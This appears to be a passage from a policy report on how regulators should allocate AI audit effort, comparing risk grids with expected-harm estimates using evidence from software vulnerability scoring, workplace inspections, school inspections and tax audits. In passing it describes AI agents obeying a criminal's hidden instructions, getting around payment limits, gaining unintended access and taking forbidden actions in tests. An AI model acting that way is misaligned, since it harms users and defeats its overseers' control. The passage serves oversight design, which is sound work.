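Companies can fix only about 15% of their open software flaws in a month, so they have to choose which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage an exploit could do. Like a capability and affordance grid, CVSS combines several judgements without estimating how often harm will occur. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will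 try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) compared numerical estimates with coarse categories on about 192,000 published software flaws in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They trained the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) on data up to October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December, and checked which ones attackers targeted over the next 30 days.

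| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, with the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS, with the same coverage | 7.3% | 82% |

The predictions covered nearly three times as many of the attacked flaws for the same amount of work, and reached the same coverage with about an eighth of the work.

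A crude category can work well if it measures something closely related to the outcome, so coarseness was only part of the problem with the severity cut-offs. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no rule of fixing any flaw for which Metasploit, a well-known hacking toolkit, included a ready-made attack. Attackers targeted 60.5% of the flaws this rule selected, compared with 6.1% of those scoring 9.1 or more on CVSS. However, the rule selected only about 1% of all flaws, so it missed most of the attacked ones.

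A later test was less favourable to EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, scored each flaw 30 days after publication and left out any that the US government had already listed as exploited. They used each method to select 5% of the flaws and counted how many of those joined the government's list in the following 180 days. Of the flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, 40 later joined the list, and EPSS selected 16 of them while CVSS selected 5. Of those published in the first quarter of 2026, 11 joined, and EPSS selected 3 while CVSS selected 4. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later joined the list were in neither selection.

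EPSS probably did worse here because the task was harder. The 2022 test included old flaws with a known history of attacks, whereas Martinuz and Ceravolo asked which new flaws would be added to the list next. An AI auditor's task is more like theirs, since the systems are new and the worst incidents may have no precedent.

Martinuz and Ceravolo also show that when a category contains more cases than anyone can handle, the result can depend on how ties are broken. Flaws tied at a score of 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list for 2025, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. Even the luckiest choice would have caught only 9 of the 40. For early 2026, the CVSS result could have been anything from 1 to 5 depending on the choice, so the choice decided which method won. A regulator with 30 systems in its top cell and time to audit 10 would face the same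 problem.

There are two limits on applying these results to AI auditing. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attempted attacks, collected automatically by sensors around the world, and no comparable network records harm by AI agents. Both tests also counted attacked flaws without weighing the damage. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS doesn't estimate damage. CVSS was designed to measure severity rather than predict attacks, so a comparison of total losses could have given a different result.

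### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

Workplace inspections provide a closer test because researchers have estimated how much harm each targeting rule would prevent. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used two injury-rate cut-offs to choose some of its inspections. Each year, it put the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. Local offices turned to the secondary list only after finishing the primary one.

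Many OSHA offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so the agency's software chose at random which ones they would inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Their sample had 16,141 cases in which a workplace was on a list and could have been chosen. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

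Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The gains were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on data OSHA would have had at the time.

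OSHA might not have needed machine learning to target inspections better. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the study's finding that targeting workplaces with the most past injuries would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's program did. OSHA used injury rates, which don't account for a workplace's size. A workshop with 50 employees and 12 injuries per 100 workers has six injuries a year, while a factory with 1,000 employees and half that rate has 60. OSHA's cut-offs would prioritise the workshop for inspection, although inspecting the factory could probably prevent more injuries. An affordance scale that leaves out the number of users has the same weakness, which a regulator could correct by counting them.

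Predicted injuries worked almost as well as predicted benefits, which is encouraging because harm is easier to predict. When Johnson and colleagues tested their injury predictions on workplaces they hadn't used to train the model, the predictions explained 68% of the variation. They couldn't test the predicted benefits this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

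This shortcut may not work for AI auditors. OSHA's inspectors follow much the same procedure everywhere and look for hazards that are often visible, so the most dangerous workplaces tend to be the ones where an inspection prevents the most injuries. AI systems, by contrast, can differ greatly in how easily auditors find their flaws.

The biggest difference is again the amount of outcome data. The workplaces in the study that OSHA didn't assign to inspection averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, so a model could learn a great deal from a few years of records. A payment agent's ordinary errors may be as frequent, but a model can't estimate how often AI systems escape human control from records that contain few or no examples.

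### How people read a risk matrix

A grid also has to work for the people who read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw flood risks either in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text. They answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood of a flood more. People who used a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

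In the second experiment, the researchers told all 1,273 participants that each step on the likelihood and impact scales meant a fivefold increase. Some saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the larger ones. People who saw the larger numbers still scored higher when Sutherland and colleagues left out questions that could be answered by reading the numbers off the scale.

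So people can lose track of the size of a risk when the labels suggest equal steps, even after it has been explained to them. "Low", "medium" and "high" probably have a similar effect, although the study didn't test them as replacements for numbers. An official who knows that harms in one cell can be a hundred times as large as those in another may still treat the cells as one step apart.

Sutherland and colleagues scored answers to questions with known solutions, so they didn't need outcome data. Their results may therefore apply to AI grids more directly than results from software security or OSHA. But they compared matrices with text, not with estimates of expected harm, and showed participants only one or two risks at a time. Most participants were also new to matrices, so professional auditors might do better.

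### What happens when the estimates are wrong

The regulator with 300 auditor-days and three systems did best when it knew how much harm was at stake in each. Suppose it now believes that audit findings could avert $10 million of harm a year in system A, the coding agent, and $100 million in system C, the retailer's assistant, when the true figures are the reverse. Its $40 million estimate for system B, the payment agent, is correct, as are its estimates of how quickly auditors find problems.

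An analyst who relied on incident reports could easily, and mistakenly, conclude that C was more dangerous than A. C's errors annoy customers every day and may reach the news, while A's worst behaviour is rare and may not have happened yet.

With these figures, the allocation formula gives A 43 days, B 113 and C 144. The regulator expects to avert $139 million of harm but averts only $68 million. Both the grid ($92.4 million) and an equal split ($86.9 million) avert more harm than this supposedly optimal plan.

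That comparison favors the grid because it assumes the regulator still puts A and B in the top tier. If the same mistaken beliefs led the regulator to put B and C there instead, A would get 60 days and B and C would get 120 each. The grid would then avert $74.6 million, more than the formula but less than an equal split.

The table shows the effect of smaller errors. In each row, the regulator's estimate for A is the true figure divided by the error, and its estimate for C is the true figure multiplied by the error. The last column assumes that the regulator assigns the top tier to the two systems it believes have the most at stake.

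| Size of each error | Days for A, B and C under the formula | Harm averted by the formula ($ million) | Harm averted by a grid based on the same beliefs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216, 65, 19 | 104.7 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 2 | 164, 80, 56 | 100.4 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 134, 88, 78 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 5 | 95, 99, 106 | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| Factor of 10 | 43, 113, 144 | 68.0 | 74.6 |

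The formula beats a grid based on the same beliefs until the error reaches a factor of about eight. Small errors don't affect the grid, but an error large enough to put A in the wrong tier costs it $17.8 million at once.

The case for a grid is stronger if its ratings don't depend on the estimates of harm. A rater can establish that A is highly capable and can change live systems without knowing how much harm its failures would cause. If A therefore stays in the top tier, the grid beats the formula once the error exceeds a factor of about 3.5, and an equal split beats the formula once the error exceeds a factor of about 4.7.

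The regulator could also assume it knows nothing about how much harm is at stake and treat the three systems as equally harmful, while still using what it knows about how quickly auditors find problems. The formula would then give A 135 days and the others 82 each, averting about $95 million. That is slightly more than the grid averts even with A in the right tier, because the grid ignores how hard A is to audit. Estimates of harm are therefore worth using here only if they are wrong by less than a factor of about three. The figures for how quickly auditors find problems could be wrong too, and few regulators will have good evidence for them.

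### The case for grids

Defenders of risk matrices can fairly say that critics compare the matrices with an ideal that few organisations can achieve. A grid takes few resources, is easy to explain and hard to dispute after the fact, and can be used by a regulator without data. These advantages are real, but some are smaller than they seem.

Once somebody has designed a grid, a rater might place an agent in a cell in an afternoon by reading its documents, whereas a panel of specialists like SaferAI's takes weeks or months to cover one kind of attack. But the rater is only this fast if they accept the documents without checking them. Estimates can also require less work per user if many people share them. One group calculates EPSS scores every day and publishes them free, so a small company can use them without building a model. A regulator could similarly commission one estimate for a widely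 used AI model and adjust it for each product.

Grids are also easier to explain than most statistical models. A developer can look up its system's cell and see which permission it would have to give up to get a lighter audit. By contrast, EPSS's third version uses 1,477 variables, and the organisation behind it doesn't publish the underlying data or source code. The OSHA researchers' *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) acknowledges that such "black box" methods raise concerns about transparency and fairness. OSHA still selects workplaces mainly by their injury rates, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*.

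A numerical method can also be simple. The first version of EPSS used 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), it achieved the same coverage as fixing every vulnerability that scored 7 or higher on CVSS, but with 1,091 fixes instead of 2,773. Counting past injuries is simpler still. Sutherland and colleagues' results suggest that people find it easier to read a rating than to understand how much worse one rating is than another, so a grid with a clear rule can still leave readers unsure how large the risk is.

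After a disaster, a regulator can point to the table and show that it followed the rule. A rule agreed in advance also makes it harder for a powerful company to talk its way out of an audit, whereas a numerical estimate with a wide range gives the company's lawyers much more to argue about. But people can still dispute the ratings in a grid, as with the payments company's coding agent, which had three defensible readings. And if the top cell is overcrowded, the regulator can't use the table to explain why it audited one system in that cell and not another.

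A grid that is hard to dispute is also hard to improve, because a rating of "medium" can't be checked against outcomes in the way a probability can. Jacobs and colleagues gave each flaw a dated probability of being attacked, so they could group flaws by that number and check whether attackers had targeted about that share of each group. They found that the predictions were close to what happened.

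The last argument, that grids work without data, is strongest for rare catastrophes. Experts' estimates of those can differ by a factor of ten or more, and errors that large made the formula worse than an equal split. *AI Harmonics* (2025) similarly argues for ranking harms by severity where loss figures are scarce or unreliable. Its method replaces those figures with an agreed order of severity, but it still needs recorded incidents to show how harms are distributed across the ranks.

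A regulator can fill in a grid without data, but the lack of data makes mistakes harder to notice. Researchers needed records of real attacks to show how many exploited flaws were missed by a plausible rule, which was to fix the most severe software flaws first. An AI grid might have a similar fault that nobody can yet detect.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Only errors that affect some systems more than others change the audit plan, so a regulator should ask how wrong the ratio between two systems' estimates could be, and whether a plausible error would rank a rare danger below a frequent nuisance. Some conclusions can hold despite large errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that, for the most advanced models in June 2026, restricting use to the developer's own staff was the only option clearly within its proposed limit on expected harm. It still calls for better-calibrated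 estimates, but describes its main contribution as the structure of the calculation rather than the precise dollar value.

Numerical estimates also help more when potential harms vary widely. Suppose A, B and C each had $50 million at stake and the rates of finding problems stayed the same. The best split of 300 days would avert only $1.4 million more than an equal split, compared with $17.8 million in the original example. A bank with ten similar agents would therefore gain little from estimating each one's risk in dollars. A national regulator whose systems range from shopping assistants to agents that run power stations would gain much more, provided its estimates could distinguish between them.

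When serious failures are rare, even a rough indicator of risk can be very useful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that signs of risk become important for early detection when few of the items auditors might examine have failed. Suppose one system in 100 has a serious flaw that an audit would reveal. Fifty audits of randomly chosen systems have about a 40% chance of finding at least one such flaw. If a cell of the grid contains systems three times as likely to have the flaw, 50 audits within that cell have about a 78% chance. The regulator can get this benefit without knowing the probability for each system, but the systems in the cell do have to be riskier.

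Whether estimates are worth the time depends on how many systems need them. In the original example, the regulator could spend up to 64 of its 300 days on perfect estimates and still avert as much harm as with the grid. If the estimates for A and C were wrong by a factor of two, as in the table, it could spend up to 40 days. A regulator with 1,000 days and 200 simple chatbots could give each a five-day audit, but spending two days on an estimate for each would use 40% of its time. It would do better to use a grid for most of them and estimate harm only for the few that look unusual.

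Numerical estimates give a dishonest developer more to manipulate. The expected fraud loss for the bank's payment agent was the product of six numbers, several of which the bank would probably supply. Understating each by 20% would cut the total by 74%, and auditors might find every figure plausible. With a grid, the developer has only two ratings to influence, and a small distortion matters only if it moves the system across a boundary, which can reduce the audit by weeks.

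OSHA's experience suggests that cut-offs don't have to invite cheating. Workplaces just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers had adjusted their reported injuries to stay below. OSHA checked a random sample of reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. The cut-offs also usually changed from year to year and used figures from two years earlier, so employers would have struggled to know what to aim for. An AI grid with fixed, published boundaries and unchecked ratings would lack these protections.

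Numerical estimates are harder to manipulate when the data come from someone other than the developer, as they do for EPSS. Even then, people may respond to the scores. Jacobs and colleagues considered that attackers might plant misleading information online or switch to flaws with low scores, but knew of no evidence that either had happened.

A single AI system may need both a numerical estimate and a coarse rating. The bank can count the thousands of errors its payment agent makes each year and add up the losses, so a numerical estimate should work well for ordinary mistakes. The bank has far less evidence about whether the agent might get around its payment limit. For that danger, a coarse rating based on the agent's skill and the access it could obtain may be a better guide than a dollar figure, and a low estimate for ordinary mistakes shouldn't offset that rating.

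## Designing a grid that allocates effort better

An agency may have to keep a grid because the law requires one, because it has too many systems to estimate the expected harm of each, or because its estimates are too unreliable to use. The grid's designer can still improve how it allocates auditors, and most of the changes take little more than staff time.

### Draw one grid for each kind of harm

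A bank's payment agent can lose money by making mistakes, by obeying a criminal's hidden instructions, or by gaining access nobody meant it to have. A better model may make fewer mistakes and still be more useful to the criminal, so a single grid can't rank systems correctly for both. The designer should draw a separate grid for each kind of harm. Raters will probably fill in no more than three or four carefully.

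Auditors then plan the work for each grid separately. If the payment agent gets a light audit for mistakes and a deep one for fraud, they spend five days on the first and 60 on the second, minus any time saved because the same reading serves both.

Combining the ratings into one score would hide the difference. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, gives equal weight to an agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity (whether it keeps its memory between sessions) in an index divided into four tiers. If the index is a simple average of scores from 0 to 1, a fully autonomous agent with no adaptability or memory scores 0.33 and falls in the second-lowest tier. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which deals with AI in finance, instead recommends a profile of ten separate ratings, so that a low rating on one can't offset a high rating on another.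 Ten ratings are too many for a grid, but the principle of keeping them separate is sound.

### Define levels that raters can check

Zheng and colleagues define ExxonMobil's capability levels by behaviour observable from outside, because levels tied to particular benchmarks go out of date. A C3 agent can analyse a dataset it is given, whereas a C4 agent can take a request for a market report and work out which data to find and which analyses to run.

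Descriptions like these will outlast a boundary such as "a time horizon of eight hours", but two raters could still disagree about a particular agent. A designer can keep the description in the grid and attach a dated test, such as ten goals of the C4 kind with a pass mark of eight. The agency can then replace the test every year without redrawing the grid.

Affordance levels are easier to check, because an inspector can try the action and see whether it works. The boundaries belong where harm is likely to jump, and a good candidate is the point at which people can no longer undo what the system does. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes that could serve as affordance levels:

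- no effect outside the system
- effects that reverse automatically
- effects that people can reverse with effort or compensation
- effects that nobody can reverse.

### Space the other boundaries by multiples

Some affordances, such as the number of users or the money an agent can move, have no natural breakpoints, so their boundaries should rise by multiples. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for Britain's National Risk Register uses a logarithmic impact scale to fit very different risks on one matrix, and the boxes cover wider ranges as the impact rises. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), a local version, sets its likelihood boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before.

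For payment agents, a designer might set boundaries at daily spending limits of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. Equal steps of $250,000 would put an agent that can spend $1,000 a day in the same level as one that can spend $200,000. The top level has no ceiling, so the designer should add another boundary once the limits of the agents in it differ by more than a factor of ten. Writing the dollar limits in the grid, instead of "medium" and "high", should help readers remember how far apart the levels are.

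This works less well for capability, because equal multiples on that axis don't correspond to equal multiples of harm. For example, an agent with ten times the time horizon of another isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous.

### Rate the access a system could obtain

The rater should settle the capability level first, then check the system's actual settings, and then list what a system with those skills could obtain under those settings. The list might include stored passwords, internet-connected services, and people or other agents who could grant it more access. After the incidents of 2026, everything on the list should count towards the rating unless somebody has shown that a barrier keeps the system from reaching it.

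Srivastava distinguishes four stages of assurance: a control exists, someone has reviewed its design, someone has measured that it works against realistic failures, and an independent party has verified the measurements. For serious harms, Srivastava gives a control no credit until it reaches the third stage. In the first test of the invented refund agent, none of 25 forced attempts completed an over-limit refund, but with so few attempts, the success rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, above Srivastava's 10% limit for a pilot. After the company added its outside check, none of 60 attempts succeeded, which lowered the upper bound to 6%.

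Raters should also multiply the failure rates of two barriers in a row only if they have evidence that the barriers fail independently. Both barriers may depend on the same password or the same supplier. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail. Without evidence of independence, that chance could be anything from zero to 10%, and the rater should use 10%.

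### Give every cell a minimum audit

English schools show what can happen when a category is exempt from routine inspection. In 2012, the government exempted schools rated "outstanding", though inspectors could still visit if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns. The exemption ended in 2020, and Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers 371 of these schools that then had a full graded inspection. Only 17% kept the top rating, while 21% fell by two grades or more. On average, the schools had gone over 13 years without an inspection, and risk assessments during that time had never raised enough concern to prompt one.

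The result probably makes the exempt schools as a group look worse than they were, because Ofsted began with those that had gone longest without inspection. The inspection standards had also changed, so nobody can say when a given school declined. Even so, screening by data had missed a great many schools that no longer deserved their rating, and an AI system can change far more in 13 weeks than a school does in a year.

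The agency can set a minimum for every cell without auditing every system every year. If there are 200 chatbots and each takes several days to set up, the agency would do better to audit a random fifth of them properly each year, without telling developers in advance which ones it will choose.

### Name the overrides in advance

A two-axis grid leaves out other causes of harm, and raters need a rule for the most important ones. The following overrides are invented, but each depends on something a rater can look up.

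| Omitted factor | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | More than 10,000 organisations run the system with the same settings | One tier deeper |
| Who is exposed | A failure could injure someone | At least a standard audit |
| Propensity | The system took a forbidden action in a test or in use during the past year | One tier deeper |
| Shared base model | More than 20 rated products use the same model | Separate audit of the model |
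| Old evidence | Nobody has checked the system's settings for six months | Highest affordance level until someone does |

Srivastava's rules for setting monitoring tiers work similarly. A rater goes down a short list and stops at the first rule that fits. A system that could do serious harm goes into the top tier if its controls are unproven or the evidence about them is outdated. One that could do severe or irreversible harm never drops below the second tier, however good its controls. The rater records which rule applied, so the developer knows what to challenge.

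Unlimited overrides would bring back the discretion that a grid is supposed to restrain. One safeguard is to let a single rater deepen an audit but require a second person and a written reason to lighten it. If raters override the grid for more than about a fifth of systems, the designer has probably left out a factor that should have its own axis.

### Re-rate when the system changes

A rating describes the system as it was when someone tested it. The obvious reasons to reassess it are a new model, tool, credential or permission, a large rise in the number of users, a weakened safeguard, and an incident. But a full re-rating after every software update would take up nearly all of the raters' time. Srivastava suggests recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, then scaling the response to the size of the change.

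| How far the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard |
| Somewhat | Nothing | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | Nothing | Nothing | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds, and "retest" means that nobody relies on the evidence for a new decision until someone has repeated the test.

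If the payments company gives its coding agent a new model, the old capability test is no longer valid. The rater also has to redo the list of what the agent could gain access to, since a more skilled agent may get past barriers that stopped the previous one. If the company only adds a tool, the capability test may still be valid, but the affordance rating changes.

The table does not account for many small patches adding up to a major change, as Srivastava acknowledges, so the agency also needs a fixed review date. No one has tested whether the procedure is practical for a large organisation.

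When agents rely on one another, a grid also needs a rule for which ratings to reopen after one agent fails. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), one agent's failed validation blocked every agent that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the rest running. A grid's owner could use the same kind of dependency map to choose which ratings to reopen. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* also proposes monitoring for systems that repeatedly approach a limit without crossing it, which would let a rater act before the first breach.

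### Rebuilding the matrix as weather forecasters did

If raters can estimate some probabilities, the designer can rebuild the grid more thoroughly. Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, did this for severe weather. They started from the British warning matrix, in which a forecaster ticks one cell for likelihood and impact, and the cell's colour gives the warning level. But a storm has many possible outcomes, and one tick can't show both that minor disruption is likely and that a disaster is unlikely but possible.

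Their version has nested severity categories. For a day's rain in Sydney, these are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres, so a day with 210 millimetres belongs to all three. The forecaster estimates a probability for each category, looks up the warning level for each, and issues the highest of the three.

Taggart and Wilke use two forecasts to explain why the categories should overlap. Suppose a warning requires a probability of at least 10%, and "moderate" means moderate and no worse.

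| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% |
| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

With separate categories, Forecast B leads to a Yellow Warning and Forecast A doesn't, because none of A's three probabilities reaches 10%, even though A is clearly more threatening. With nested categories, A's 27% chance of at least moderate rain is enough for a warning. Nesting also prevents the trick of making a warning disappear by splitting one category into two.

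An audit grid for one kind of harm could follow the same pattern, with the agency's minimum audit replacing "no warning". In this invented version, the losses are those a system might cause over the coming year.

| Probability | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | Standard | Deep | Deep |
| 5% to 25% | Light | Standard | Deep |
| 1% to 5% | Light | Light | Standard |
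| Under 1% | Light | Light | Light |

Suppose a rater gives an agent a 20% chance of causing a loss of at least $1 million, a 4% chance of at least $10 million and a 2% chance of at least $100 million. The first two estimates lead to a light audit and the third to a standard one, so the agent gets a standard audit. A rater who had to choose one cell might well have picked the most likely loss, and the agent would have received only a light audit.

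This design uses capability and affordances as evidence for the probabilities, not as axes. An agency that wants to keep them as axes can nest the affordance levels. The rater would then estimate the chance that the coding agent could at least read outside its workspace, and the chance that it could at least change live systems. If the second chance were high enough, the agent would get the deeper audit, even if the design document describes a sealed workspace.

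Taggart and Wilke also derive the probability thresholds from how bad each kind of error would be. In their flood-warning example, residents consider a missed flood three times as bad as a false alarm, so the town should issue the warning once the probability reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose a deep audit costs $300,000 and would avert $6 million of harm if the system is dangerous. Skipping a needed audit then loses a net $5.7 million, which is 19 times the $300,000 lost on an unnecessary one, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If the agency has no spare auditors, the threshold should be based on the harm they could have averted elsewhere instead of the $300,000. That harm may be much larger, which would raise the threshold.

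### Scoring raters for honesty

The other half of the method is a score for checking forecasts against what happened. Each threshold in the matrix has two penalties. At a 5% threshold, a rater who put the probability above 5% gets a penalty of 0.05 if the loss doesn't happen, and one who put it below 5% gets a penalty of 0.95 if it does. A rater who believes the probability is 8% can expect a penalty of 0.046 for reporting that it is above the threshold and 0.076 for reporting that it is below, so the rater does better by reporting honestly. Taggart and Wilke prove that this holds for the whole matrix, whatever weights the agency gives the thresholds.

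A simulation of a million days of heat warnings tested how well the score separates good forecasters from bad. A forecaster who used all the available information and reported it honestly had an average penalty of 0.066. Two others with the same information, one who warned too readily and one who warned too rarely, each had about 0.069. A forecaster with much poorer information had 0.188. The score ranked them correctly, but slanting the forecasts raised the penalty by only about 5%. An agency would need very many outcomes to catch a developer that slants its estimates a little, and the developer would save money on its audit in the meantime.

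Weather services can check their forecasts against rainfall measured every day, whether or not anyone issued a warning, but AI auditors have few serious losses to learn from. Audits can also prevent the losses that raters predict. If a deep audit finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the loss never happens, and the rater's correct warning counts as a false alarm. An agency can partly avoid this by scoring predictions about what auditors will find instead of predictions about losses.

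Taggart and Wilke say their framework suits other fields only if the matrix already models the risk adequately, and nesting the categories doesn't fix an inadequate matrix. The framework also doesn't account for how easily auditors find problems. The choice of weights can also change which system ranks higher. In a test on a 2023 tropical cyclone, one of two forecasting systems scored better than the other under one set of weights and worse under another. An agency should therefore publish its weights before it sees any results.

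### Let expected harm divide the days within a tier

A grid can set the budget for a whole tier without fixing the length of each audit. In the example with 300 auditor-days, the grid put the coding agent A and the payment agent B in the top tier with 120 days each, and gave the retailer's assistant C 60 days. A hybrid scheme keeps these tier totals but uses the allocation formula to divide the top tier's 240 days, giving A about 181 days and B about 59.

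The hybrid averts $101.1 million of harm a year, compared with $92.4 million under the plain grid and $86.9 million under an equal split. The best possible split averts $104.7 million, so the hybrid achieves roughly 80% of the available gain over an equal split. It falls short because C has more days than it needs. Cutting C to 40 days and giving the other 20 to the top tier would raise the total to $103.6 million.

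The hybrid also limits the damage from bad estimates. In the following table, the regulator underestimates the harm at stake for A and overestimates it for C by the same factor. A still stays in the top tier because its rating depends on its skill and access.

| Size of each error | Formula alone ($ million averted) | Hybrid ($ million averted) | Grid alone ($ million averted) |
|---|---|---|---|
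| None | 104.7 | 101.1 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 2 | 100.4 | 99.9 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 5 | 85.4 | 95.7 | 92.4 |
| Factor of 10 | 68.0 | 91.1 | 92.4 |

The hybrid fixes C's budget, so even very bad estimates can only cause a regulator to misdivide the days between A and B. It does slightly worse than the formula when the estimates are good and much better when they are bad, so it is a sensible choice for a regulator that doesn't know how good its estimates are. The regulator only needs to estimate how systems in the same tier compare with one another. But if the raters put A in the wrong tier, dividing the days well within each tier can't make up for it.

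### Continuous scores instead of tiers

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes building the tiers on top of continuous scales that track who makes the decisions, how far a system runs without people, and who answers for the results. Lenders already do something similar when they score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes.

The proposal tracks how people use a system as well as what they allow it to do, which is its most useful part for an auditor. A hospital might record how often doctors overrule a diagnostic tool. If they almost never do, the tool is making the decisions, even though its documents describe it as advisory. ExxonMobil could track the same figure for the engineering system that it allows only to give advice.

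A continuous score can also avoid a sudden jump in audit length at a tier boundary. Suppose an agency scores systems from 0 to 1 and sets the length of an audit at 5 × 12ˢ days, where s is the score. Audits then range from five days to 60, and a system scoring 0.5 gets about 17. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 adds less than a day, so a developer gains almost nothing by keeping its agent just under a boundary. *MI9* loses this advantage by dividing its index into tiers. Agents at 0.50 and 0.51 fall in different tiers, while agents at 0.51 and 0.75 get the same treatment.

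However, a smooth formula is no more accurate than the score that goes into it, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that measuring a system's position on their scales is an unsolved problem. They also warn that categories that shift too often would respond to noise and leave companies unsure of the rules. They suggest keeping legal tiers as a baseline and adjusting oversight within them, which is close to the hybrid.

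### Check the scheme against what auditors find

An agency that audits mainly its top cells will learn very little about the rest. Tax authorities have the same problem. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Internal Revenue Service to measure it in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They used the results of the service's random research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year to audit.

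| Way of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found ($ million) | Average error in estimating underpayment across all taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predicted underpayment | 43.6 | 16.4% |
| The same, with a share chosen at random | 41.3 | 6.1% |
| Random choice weighted towards high risk | 41.5 | 0.4% |
| Entirely random | 12.7 | 1.5% |

Choosing a share at random cut the error by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The weighted method removed nearly all the systematic error, but its estimates varied much more between runs. Henderson and colleagues could reduce that variation by guaranteeing every risk group a minimum chance of selection.

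An AI regulator could likewise reserve a tenth of its days for random audits, most of them in low cells. Taking 30 of the 300 days away from A, B and C would reduce the harm averted by at most about $5.4 million, minus any harm the random audits avert. If 59 random audits in a low cell find no serious flaw, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the systems there have one that such an audit would detect. Srivastava adds that the choice of systems to audit must not depend on the tier rules the audits are meant to test, and that a lack of reported problems in a system nobody monitors isn't evidence of safety.

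The regulator should also compare what auditors find per day in each cell, but the average can mislead. Under the plain grid, the last day on A averts around eight times as much harm as the last day on B, yet the averages make the split look about right, at about $376,000 of harm averted per day on A and $324,000 on B. If auditors record the date and seriousness of each finding, the regulator can see where they are still finding serious problems in the final weeks and lengthen those audits.

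Incidents are the hardest results to interpret. The regulator should keep the rating each system had before an incident, along with the number of systems in that cell and how heavily people used them. But if deep audits work, the top cells may have the fewest incidents, so a good grid could appear to rank risk backwards. To account for this, the regulator could choose some middle-tier systems at random for a deeper audit and compare their later incidents with those of similar systems that had the usual one. Rare disasters will provide too few cases for this comparison, so the regulator will have to rely on findings and near misses.

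### A checklist for judging someone else's grid

- What does a cell require: auditor-days, access for auditors, or only safeguards?
- Have two raters, working separately and gathering their own evidence, placed the same systems in the same cells?
- Where would the grid put a skilled agent in a sealed workspace that contains a stored password?
- How many times more harm could the worst system in a cell do than the mildest, and does the top cell have a ceiling?
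- Could a system in the lowest cell go five years without an audit?
- When a cell holds more systems than auditors can examine, who chooses among them, and on what basis?
- Who can lower a rating, and what happens to it when the developer adds a tool or changes the model?
- What finding would persuade the grid's owner to redraw it, and is anyone collecting the data that could produce that finding?
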